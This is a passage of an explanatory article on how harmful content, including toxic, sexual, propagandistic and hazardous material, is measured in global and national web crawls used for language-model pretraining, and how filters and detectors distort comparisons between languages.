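# Do curated national web crawls carry different hazardous knowledge than global crawls?

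## What are national and global web crawls, and what counts as hazardous knowledge?

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a body of text, or corpus, that often contains trillions of tokens. That is too much for anyone to read, so developers collect it automatically, mostly from the public web.

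A global crawl is a web collection gathered without regard to country, or a mostly English corpus that developers filtered from one. A national corpus is a text collection built for one language or country. Whether the two differ in harmful content depends on where their text came from and how it was selected. Nearly every open corpus starts from Common Crawl.

### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search firms had. By its own description, its archive goes back to 2008 and now exceeds 10 petabytes, with a new crawl added roughly every month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models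 released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

A web crawl collects only a sample of the web. Common Crawl never copies a whole site, and it mostly keeps a page's HTML and leaves out the images. Its crawler chooses pages from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and it ranks their domains by harmonic centrality. Every other domain on the web adds to a domain's score the inverse of the number of link steps needed to get from it to the domain being scored, so a domain one step away adds 1 and a domain two steps away adds ½. Domains with high scores get into the crawl, and the crawler fetches more of their pages.

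The result leans towards well-connected sites, though less than one might expect. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ranked the domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl by PageRank, a related link score. The top 1% of domains (universities, national news outlets, government bodies, big platforms) held about 29% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. Small businesses, local clubs and personal sites held the rest. The date of a crawl also matters. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, against almost none before 2022, with a higher share in English than in other languages. Comparing a national corpus from 2019 with a global crawl from 2026 therefore partly means comparing two periods of the web.

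The lean towards English is stronger. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages but only about 18% of the world's speakers. Part of the reason is that the web itself leans towards English. The crawler's location also contributes. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that its machines are in the United States, and a site with several language versions may send the English one to an American visitor. Common Crawl now asks speakers of other languages to submit addresses of sites they know.

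Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive. Its director told Baack that "the pages we removed might be of value to downstream users", such as a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in some country. The one exception is spam, which staff step in manually to manage because a network of junk pages can trap the crawler. Some site owners, including the New York Times and Facebook, also block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl leaves all other filtering to the people who build corpora from the archive.

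### Three things called a national corpus

People use "a German corpus" to mean at least three different things, which differ a lot in what they can show about national and global crawls.

The most common kind is a **language slice**. Developers take a global crawl and use a language detector to sort its pages by language. OSCAR, mC4, FineWeb2 and HPLT all work this way, though HPLT's latest version also adds pages from the Internet Archive, a separate American web archive. These slices can be huge. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss language model of the same name, lists 427.7 million German documents in FineWeb2, about 9% of that corpus.

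A language slice comes from the same source as the global crawl. If the German slice of FineWeb2 turns out to hold less hate speech than English text from the same archive, either the German-language web, as Common Crawl samples it, has less hate speech, or the filters treated the two languages differently. The slice is also defined by language rather than country, so it includes German-language pages from Austria and Switzerland but excludes an English page from a Berlin company. Pages can be sorted by domain ending instead, but this captures only some of a country's pages. Country endings such as .de or .fi made up about 42% of the addresses in an early 2025 crawl, by Common Crawl's count, and a German shop can use .com.

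A **separate crawl**, such as the German Academic Web, starts from a country's own websites. Twice a year since 2012, the German Academic Web's crawler has started from roughly 150 domains of German institutions that can award doctorates and followed links within them. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) turned 26 of these crawls into a corpus of 122 million documents. They searched for near-copies of its German documents in three existing German corpora, two of them drawn from Common Crawl, and found no candidate match for 88%. So a separate crawl can bring in text that the usual slices lack. That text need not be in the national language, since English supplies 35% of the tokens in this corpus and German 33%. National web archives are also crawls of this kind, but Idahl and colleagues note that their keepers usually organise them for historical access, not as data for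 language models.

An **assembled collection** is built with little or no crawling. Its makers take text from libraries, courts, parliaments and newspapers, where somebody has already selected and often edited it. The main German example is German Commons, which draws on 41 openly licensed sources.

Training sets often mix these sources. Chan, Schweter and Möller (2020) trained the models in *German's Next Language Model* on 145 gigabytes from the German part of OSCAR, 10 gigabytes of subtitles, parliamentary speeches and books, 6 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 2.4 gigabytes of court decisions. The OSCAR text, which comes from Common Crawl, made up 89% of the total. Chan and colleagues warned that it contained a lot of explicit material and that their keyword filter might not have caught all of it.

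### One page on its way through the filters

Suppose a hospital in Kassel has a page, in German, about breast cancer screening. We can trace what happens to it between the archive and a training corpus using *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes its steps in order. Other corpora use similar steps in a different order.

The first check compares only the page's address against a blocklist, which is a list of words or web addresses used to remove documents. FineWeb2's blocklist is meant to remove adult sites, and the method comes from RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus. According to Baack, RefinedWeb used 4.6 million addresses from a list that the University of Toulouse maintains, mainly so that schools can regulate internet use. The hospital's page passes because its address is not on such a list.

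Next, a program extracts the text by stripping out the HTML code, the menu and the cookie notice and keeping the article. This step can discard a lot of material. In the German Academic Web, Idahl and colleagues lost 58% of all captured web pages because extraction failed or the text fell short of the 300-character minimum.

Then a language detector assigns the page a language label and a confidence score. FineWeb2 sets the cut-off for each language at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The German cut-off is 0.82. The hospital's page should score well above that, but a page that switches between German and English might not, and would then be left out of the German slice.

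Next, the software removes duplicates. It compares documents by short runs of words (five words at a time in FineWeb2), groups those that are nearly the same, and keeps one from each group. If the hospital and two hundred other clinics copied their text from the same national health leaflet, only one copy remains. The same happens to an insult pasted into two hundred forums, so this step can change how much toxic text a corpus contains even though it doesn't assess toxicity.

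The remaining documents go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps those judged well written or educational. FineWeb2 uses rules, such as requiring a page to contain at least two very common words of its language and not to repeat itself too much. Penedo and colleagues set the limits using statistics on each language, since a word-length limit that suits Chinese would not suit German. Users of the corpus may filter it again. For German and 19 other large languages, *Apertus* kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality.

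Many pipelines also filter by word list, which could remove the hospital's screening page. In *mOSCAR*, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of text and images in 163 languages from Common Crawl. They removed every document that contained two different words from a list of toxic words for its language. They note that the English list includes "breast". If the German list has the equivalent, one other listed word on the screening page would be enough to remove it. To check the filter, they read 1,000 removed documents in each of two languages, English and French, and reported 568 with toxic content. The filter evidently removed a lot of harmless text too.

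Futeral and colleagues also filtered out adult content by searching all documents for a pattern of English words. This removed 0.5% of documents on average, mostly English ones. Such a filter would leave a German subset with more sexual content than an English one, even if the German and English webs were equally explicit.

None of the steps above screens for weapons-related or otherwise dangerous technical information. If anything, quality filters probably favour it, because a clear, orderly explanation of a laboratory procedure resembles the educational text they are meant to keep.

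### Four kinds of harmful content

That gap is one reason to distinguish between kinds of harmful content. They come from different places on the web, and a filter for one kind may have no effect on another.

**Toxic language** is text that insults, threatens, demeans or promotes harm, as judged by a stated rubric. A mild example is a forum comment telling fans of a rival football club that they are idiots and should stay at home. Word lists are bad at distinguishing toxic text from topical text, which discusses a harmful subject without promoting the harm. A newspaper report on a trial for online threats is topical even if it quotes the threats, and the screening page is topical too.

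**Sexual content** includes material that insults no one, such as an adult video shop's catalogue. Developers have put most of their filtering effort into this category, partly because sexual material tends to be on dedicated sites whose addresses they can block.

**Propaganda and disinformation** can be polite, grammatical and free of blocklisted words. If a government newspaper reports a doubled harvest in a year when the harvest fell, a reader has to know the facts, or at least the publisher, to recognise the problem. Counting pages by publisher gives a rough idea of scale. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media outlets supply between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pages that each crawl contributed to FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2. This share doesn't measure propaganda, because it includes editorially independent public broadcasters, and government-controlled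 outlets also publish ordinary news such as football results. Controlled outlets' share of these state media pages rose from under 40% in 2013 to 85% in early 2025.

**Hazardous knowledge** is technical information that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A small-scale example is the warning on a bottle of bleach not to mix it with ammonia, which is meant to keep people safe but also tells them how to make a poisonous gas. Hazardous knowledge has no typical tone and can appear in a textbook or dissertation as easily as in an extremist forum, so a corpus of university publications could contain a fair amount of it but almost no insults.

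Published figures do not always follow these divisions. Idahl and colleagues, for instance, labelled documents with an annotation model called propella and counted as a safety concern anything marked "mildly concerning", "NSFW" (not safe for work, usually meaning sexual), "harmful" or "illegal". A low total on that measure does not show which of the four kinds is rare.

### Prevalence and absolute count

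One corpus can contain more of something than another by prevalence or by absolute count. Prevalence is the share of documents in a corpus that have some property, and the absolute count is the number of such documents. Suppose a national corpus has 1 million documents, 2,000 of them insulting, and a global crawl has 1 billion documents, 1 million of them insulting. The prevalence of insulting documents is twice as high in the national corpus (0.2% versus 0.1%), but the global crawl has 500 times as many of them.

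Whether prevalence or total count matters more depends on how the corpus is used. Prevalence is the right guide for a developer who trains on a million documents from either source, who should expect about 2,000 insults from the national corpus and 1,000 from the global crawl. For a rare piece of technical knowledge, the count may be more informative, because a share that rounds to zero can still amount to hundreds of documents in a very large crawl.

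A crawl can have a higher share of academic text than another crawl but less of it in total. Idahl and colleagues compared German PDF files from the academic crawl with German PDF files from Common Crawl. Academic research made up 66% of the documents in the academic crawl and 11% in the Common Crawl set. But the Common Crawl set was much larger, so it contained more academic text overall, with 42.6 billion tokens compared with 34.0 billion.

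A share can be measured in documents or in tokens, and the two can differ because documents vary in length. Across the whole academic corpus, PDF files are 9% of the documents and 27% of the tokens. The mix that a model trains on may also differ from the published corpus. Penedo and colleagues recommend repeating some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies of them the crawl originally held, which would give the contents of those documents more weight.

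## How is harmful text counted, and how much do global crawls contain?

People can't read a whole crawl, so auditors estimate how much of it is toxic by labeling a sample with software. They began with word lists and later added trained classifiers, then a measure of how surprising a text is, and most recently large language models that follow written instructions. In a single sample of Common Crawl, the share of pages that count as hateful ranges from 1.2% to 17.8%, depending on the method and its settings.

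### Word lists

The simplest method counts the pages that contain words from a list. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) used it in *What's in the Box?*, an early audit of Common Crawl. They drew a random 1% of the files from the November and December 2020 crawl, which held 2.6 billion pages. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, or about 115 gigabytes of text. They searched for hate speech using terms from Hatebase, a dictionary of hateful expressions, and for sexual content using a list of terms from adult websites.

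The share of pages flagged depended on how many listed terms a page had to contain. At least one hate term appeared in 17.78% of pages, at least three in 6.38%, and at least ten in 1.16%. Luccioni and Viviano chose a threshold of three because single matches produce many false alarms. For sexual terms, the same thresholds gave 2.36%, 1.36% and 0.73%.

Word lists can flag harmless text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied a refined version of the Hatebase list to English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. The five most frequent matches included "slave", which is common in histories of the Atlantic slave trade, and "married to", which is common in biographies. Lists can also miss harmful text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that people can express hatred through innuendo, without using any listed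 word.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. Its makers dropped every document that contained even one word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed, as one would expect, since a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

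Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 topic clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

The list also affected some groups much more than others. Using a program that classifies varieties of English, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Part of this gap may be circular, because the list contains a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and the program, which was trained on tweets, may use the same word to recognise the dialect. The findings on identity terms do not have this problem. Of the terms they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed.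 In a hand-read sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not sexual or offensive, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar bias against women when they ran C4's list on the 2024 pages. It flagged sentences containing 4.2% of all mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Across the harm filters they tried, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. This explains some of the difference and shows that a filter aimed at a topic will remove mentions of people associated with it.

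Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. Blocklists can also distort comparisons between corpora. If the makers of one corpus have already filtered it with a blocklist, a count using the same list will be zero, however much hateful text remains.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, so it can take a word's context into account. Luccioni and Viviano ran two classifiers on their sample. HateSonar, a fairly simple statistical model trained on posts from web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02% of pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. These rates seem to agree fairly well with the 6.38% from the word list.

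The methods gave similar totals, but when Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages, they found that each method had picked up a different kind of hate speech. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano concluded that "we are far from a general purpose dataset-filtering approach".

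Stranisci and Hardmeier later measured this kind of disagreement. They took three classifiers that developers had used on real training data and ran them on sentences that name a person. Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, flagged 459 sentences at a strict threshold, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier from the makers of the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who replaced one of these last two classifiers with the other would remove a similar amount of text, but most of the removed text would be different.

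Classifiers also have trouble with long texts. Most were trained on posts of a sentence or two, but a web page can run to thousands of words. The usual workaround is to split the page into pieces, score each piece and keep the highest score, so one quoted threat can make a long court report count as toxic.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference model, often one that has learned from Wikipedia. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

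perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model had to guess among 50 equally likely tokens each time. Plain encyclopaedic prose gets a low score, and keyword spam gets a high one. Developers use this as a cheap quality filter, and Luccioni and Viviano wanted to know whether it also removes harmful text. They ranked their pages by perplexity and split them into three equal groups.

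| What the method looked for | All pages | Least surprising third | Most surprising third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| At least 1 hate term | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
| At least 3 hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech, by HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech, by DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

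Filtering by perplexity works well against pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms were about 25 times as common in the highest-perplexity third as in the lowest, probably because so many of them are lists of search terms. Filtering by perplexity does little against hate speech. A racist essay in complete sentences resembles an encyclopaedia article more closely than a harmless page of product codes does. DELIMIT flagged slightly more pages in the lowest-perplexity third than in the highest. Both rates were above the overall 5.24%, so the middle third must have had the lowest rate, about 4.3%.

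These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the crawl is six years old and was made before AI-written pages became common. Also, none of the three methods could reliably distinguish pages that promote hatred from pages that report on it.

### Large models with a rubric

More recent audits give a large language model each page and a rubric that defines each label. The model returns a label and often a short reason. It should label the hospital page on breast cancer screening correctly, because it can take the whole text into account.

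In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score pages from FineWeb on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. They found that two older tools, profanity-check and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, matched these scores very poorly. Because the scores are themselves a model's judgement, the mismatch shows that the older tools measure something different, but it is only indirect evidence that they are worse.

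The scores also depend on the quality of the model. When Maini and colleagues tried smaller models with the same rubric, the Llama models often scored pages 4 or 5 that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had both scored 0. One such page described a student's robotic sunglasses, which lower a shade when the sun comes out. Llama 3.1-8B scored it 4, citing a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama model scored a regional climate forecast 3, citing financial advice and harmful activity.

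Large models are too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so auditors often use one to label a sample, train a small classifier on those labels and run the classifier on the rest. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier of Maini and colleagues to about 500 million documents from Dolma 3, the open training mix of the Olmo models. Documents that scored 3 or higher contained 5.5% of the tokens. That figure is probably an overestimate, because Maini and colleagues tuned their classifiers to miss as little unsafe text as possible and accepted more false alarms. It is also a share of tokens, so it can't be compared directly with shares of pages.

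### Three million pages, sorted by intent

The most detailed count so far comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), in which a Microsoft team had GPT-4o label one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The rubric covers five subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and propaganda), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each subject, a page is labeled safe if it is unrelated to the subject, and otherwise topical or toxic. For example, a BBC article on why some people believe the earth is flat is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

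To check the labels, Mendu and colleagues built a test set of 491 pages. They started with a million random Common Crawl pages and used a broad prompt to narrow these to about 50,000 that might involve any of the five subjects. They picked pages from this set for every category and added some unrelated ones. Two specialists with more than five years' experience labelled each page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

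On this test, GPT-4o with the rubric had a precision of 87% (the share of the pages it flagged that really were toxic) and a recall of 79% (the share of the toxic pages that it flagged). Perspective API had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 51%, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. The comparison is a bit unfair to Perspective, which was built mainly to detect insults and sexual language, not conspiracy theories or drug guides. Mendu and colleagues also refined their prompt using this test set, which may inflate its scores. On a separate set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, the prompt again had much higher recall than Perspective (91% against 55%), but its precision was lower (72% against 82%).

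The prompt's results depend heavily on the model that runs it. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages in the test set, Google's smaller Gemma 2 found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop with other models because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4o. Counts made with different models may therefore differ greatly even if the corpora are identical.

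Here is what GPT-4o found in the three million pages, as a share of all pages in each corpus:

| Subject | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
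| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| All subjects | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A page can belong to several categories, so the category figures sometimes add up to more than the total. With a million pages per corpus, random sampling shifts the totals by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and labelling errors are a much bigger concern.

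The specialists marked at most 167 of the 491 test pages as toxic. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324, or roughly 6%. Its error rate on ordinary pages must be lower, because it flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl in total. That makes sense, since the test set consisted largely of hard cases and much of the web is product listings. But the test can't show how much lower the rate is. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless pages, almost a quarter of the pages it flagged in Common Crawl would be false alarms.

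The error rates also differ by subject. Precision was 89% and recall 87% for sexual content, compared with 73% and 61% for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues blame the lower figures on what they call reporting pages, which relay someone's hateful statement or describe a violent incident without endorsing it.

Luccioni and Viviano's older audit fits this pattern. Their word list flagged between 0.7% and 2.4% of pages for sexual content, and GPT-4o labeled 2.2% as toxic in that category, which is close for two such different methods on different samples. For hate, their three main measures gave 4% to 6.4%, twenty to thirty times the 0.2% from GPT-4o. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since Mendu and colleagues count only pages that promote hatred or violence, but adding their topical pages on the subject raises the total to only 1.4%. Published rates of hate speech in web crawls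 are therefore almost meaningless without the method, while rates of explicit sexual content are fairly consistent across methods.

### How filtering can raise a share

C4 and FineWeb both come from Common Crawl, so the table roughly shows what filtering does. FineWeb has nearly the same share of toxic pages as the raw crawl (3.9% against 4.1%), but the mix of categories is different. Sexual content fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, while the other four toxic categories together rose from about 2.1% to about 3.4%. Among those four, self-inflicted harm rose from 0.9% to 1.6% and ideological harm tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%.

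No filter adds toxic pages. The share rises because the filter removes harmless pages even faster. Take 1,000 pages, nine of which promote self-harm. Suppose a quality filter drops 500 pages, mostly product listings, menus and half-empty templates, but only one of the nine. Eight of the remaining 500 pages now promote self-harm, and the share has risen from 0.9% to 1.6%, although the absolute number has gone down. An advice page on extreme dieting can be fluent, well organised and several paragraphs long, so it passes a quality filter more easily than a list of shoe sizes does. (Mendu and colleagues found that extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts accounted for 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm.)

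There is good evidence that quality filtering can raise the share of harmful text in a crawl. Mendu and colleagues ran a topic classifier on Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Common Crawl had relatively more shopping pages, while C4 and FineWeb had more news, health, law and writing about society. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the effect more directly by training two quality filters and running them on Common Crawl sentences, some of which other tools had flagged as harmful. A filter that favoured Wikipedia-like text kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the flagged ones. A filter that favoured pages with popular links on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. If 1% of the original sentences had been flagged, flagged sentences would make up about 1.26% of the text kept by the Reddit-based filter.

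Crawl dates may also explain part of the difference. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, while FineWeb draws on many crawls, so the three samples do not show the same pages before and after filtering.

C4 has the lowest toxic total, 2.1%, probably in part because its blocklist removes any page that contains even one listed word. The blocklist also appears to have removed topical sexual content. From Common Crawl to C4, the topical share roughly doubled or more in every other category, but for sexual content it stayed at 0.5%, compared with 1.4% in FineWeb. This matches Dodge and colleagues' finding that many of the documents the blocklist removed were about medicine and health.

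A tool that can't tell topical text from toxic text would flag roughly the sum of the two, or about 7.5% of pages in Common Crawl, 8.9% in C4 and 14.5% in FineWeb. It would rank the filtered FineWeb as nearly twice as harmful as the raw Common Crawl, mainly because FineWeb holds more journalism and health advice. A word-list count would similarly overstate the harm in a national corpus full of newspapers.

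A comparison between a national corpus and a global crawl is fair only if both are at the same stage of filtering. Otherwise, a carefully filtered German corpus could have a higher share of self-harm or conspiracy pages than raw Common Crawl even if German websites carried no more of them than other sites.

Mendu and colleagues audited only English text, and detection errors vary by language, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for German or French. They note that definitions of harm may also differ between cultures. For example, a page recommending head massages could offend readers in cultures where the head is sacred. The rubric also has no category for biological or chemical weapons. The closest is illegal activities, where smuggling made up 47% of the toxic pages and hacking 33%. Labels in that category depend on intent, and the rubric lists ethical hacking tutorials as topical,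 so a page can explain how to break into a computer and still count as text worth keeping.

### Searching a whole corpus

Samples can be used to estimate how often common text appears, but they often miss rare text. If one page in ten million contains a particular text, a sample of a million pages will probably include no such pages, even though the German part of FineWeb2 would have about 43.

For this reason, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for training data that lists, for every word, the documents containing it. They indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2 as filtered by the SwissAI project, about 1.5 terabytes of text. The German part was 634 gigabytes and the Swiss German part 0.1 gigabytes. They also indexed 95 crawls from a collection of FineWeb's more educational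 English pages, and ran test searches on three of them. Users can search for an exact phrase, any of several words, or near-spellings, and most searches take a fraction of a second.

The example searches show that much reading is still needed afterwards to tell which pages are harmful. A list of German abusive expressions included "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your gob". The top results included a joke encyclopaedia, a page of humorous sayings, and a shop selling a mug with a band's slogan on it. A search of the English pages for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for people accused of pretending to be transgender, returned an investment firm called Transtrend. A search for "vaccines cause autism" found pages that make this claim, but also a parenting site that explains why it is false and a report on judges who rejected it.

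Altemir Marinas and colleagues report the number of hits per search term, not the share of toxic pages, and these results show why one shouldn't convert hits into a share. The main search mode also trims word endings by English rules, which works poorly for German, though an exact mode avoids this. The index is most useful for looking up a specific phrase or technical term, where a person can open every hit.

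Another newer method examines tokens instead of documents. Developers commonly choose a model's tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the neighbouring characters that occur together most often. If spam sites repeat a phrase often enough, it becomes a token of its own, so the list of tokens reveals some of what is common in the corpus. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used token statistics from samples to audit 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026. The audit found polluted text in many of the open corpora, though the amounts varied widely. The Common Crawl snapshots were highly polluted, and the kind of pollution changed over the years.

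## Does harmful content differ between languages and countries?

Published audits report large differences in harmful content between languages. In one corpus, readers found pornography in 5% of French lines and 1% of English ones. In a later version of the same corpus, German text has about a fifth as many adult-content tags as English text, relative to its size. Detectors and filters could account for most of these differences, because both perform differently across languages. The evidence is stronger for material from a particular country, such as state news and gambling spam.

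### How equal corpora can look unequal

A toxicity detector misses some toxic documents and flags some harmless ones. Let p be the true share of toxic documents in a corpus, r the detector's recall (the share of toxic documents that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that it flags). The detector then reports

observed rate = p·r + (1 − p)·f

The first term covers toxic documents that the detector caught, and the second covers harmless documents that it flagged by mistake.

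Detector errors can make one language look more toxic than another when the two are equally toxic. Suppose exactly 2% of documents are toxic in each of two languages. In the first, the detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Out of 100,000 documents, it flags 1,600 toxic ones and 490 harmless ones, for a measured toxicity rate of 2.1%. In the second, the detector was trained on fewer examples and has a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 1,000 toxic documents and 1,960 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 3.0%. The second corpus therefore looks about 40% more toxic than the first, and about two-thirds of its flagged documents are harmless.

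Errors can also reverse a real difference. If 3% of documents in a third language are toxic, a detector with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 2.0% of that language's documents. The third language then appears slightly less toxic than the first, even though its share of toxic documents is 50% higher.

This problem gets worse as the content gets rarer. As p approaches zero, the first term disappears and the observed rate approaches f. GPT-4o put hateful and violent pages at 0.2% of Common Crawl. At that level, a measured difference between languages can easily be mostly a difference in false-positive rates.

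Language detectors have the same problem, which Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, worked through for rare languages. If a share x of the web is in the language, then the share of collected text that really is in that language is

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

In their example, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate is run on a web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. The detector finds 9,900 of them but also picks up about 10 million pages in other languages, so less than 0.1% of the resulting corpus is in the target language.

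An auditor who knows r and f can correct for them by rearranging the first formula to p = (observed rate − f) / (r − f). But this requires hand-labelled web pages in each language, such as the 491 English pages that Mendu and colleagues used.

Even a single commercial tool may not score toxicity the same way in every language. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used Perspective API because it covers 17 languages. According to the paper, the API has a shared multilingual model but also uses separate single-language models for German and Portuguese, so German and French scores may come from different models.

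Jain and colleagues also roughly checked whether toxicity scores are consistent across languages. They machine-translated toxic texts into nine languages and scored both versions. The scores of the originals and translations had a correlation of 0.725, so one score explains about half of the variation in the other. Translation errors probably explain part of the rest. A correlation also can't show whether one language gets consistently higher scores, which matters most when comparing rates.

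### What human readers found

Human readers avoid some of these problems. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to review 205 language-specific parts of five multilingual corpora. The volunteers labelled up to about 100 random lines for most languages, with one volunteer per line. They mainly checked whether the text was usable and in the right language, but they also flagged offensive and pornographic lines.

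Offensive lines were rare, averaging 0.14% per language in OSCAR and 0.06% in mC4, while pornography was more common. Most samples of 100 lines per language would contain no offensive lines, so the audit can't be used to rank languages by hate speech.

Both corpora are language slices of Common Crawl. OSCAR's makers removed duplicates but did no other filtering. The makers of mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, also dropped pages with too little text and pages that contained words from a list of obscenities. These are the pornography rates for five languages that volunteers checked in both:

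| Language | OSCAR (no word filter) | mC4 (word filter) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 5% | 0% |
| Dutch | 4% | 0% |
| Italian | 2% | 0% |
| Chinese | 1% | 0% |
| English | 1% | 0% |

Spanish, which volunteers checked only in OSCAR, had 3%.

The differences between languages are based on only a few lines. Five pornographic lines out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and one out of 100 with a rate of just above 0% to about 5%, so French and English could have the same rate.

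The difference between the two corpora is much better supported. Across the five languages, volunteers flagged 13 of about 500 lines in OSCAR and none of about 500 in mC4, which would almost never happen by chance if the rates were equal. Some of the gap comes from length, since the OSCAR lines were two to three times as long and so more likely to include something pornographic, but the word filter is the most likely reason for most of it. Comparing French from mC4 with English from OSCAR would suggest that the French web is cleaner than the English one, while the French and English samples from OSCAR suggest the opposite.

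In OSCAR, 0.48% of lines were pornographic when every language counts equally, and 1.63% when languages are weighted by size, so the large languages had a higher share. In mC4 the large languages had a lower share, and the corresponding figures were 0.36% and 0.08%. A word filter that works best in widely spoken languages would produce this pattern. The mC4 samples with some pornography included Hindi (2.5%), Hausa (2%) and Sundanese (2%).

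The audit provides little evidence about German. Volunteers did not check the German part of OSCAR. They found no pornography in about 100 German lines from mC4 or in the German sample from ParaCrawl, a corpus of translated sentence pairs taken from selected websites. In CCAligned, a corpus of sentence pairs taken from Common Crawl, 2% of the German sample was pornographic. All of these results are compatible with a true rate of 1%.

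### When the text is in the wrong language

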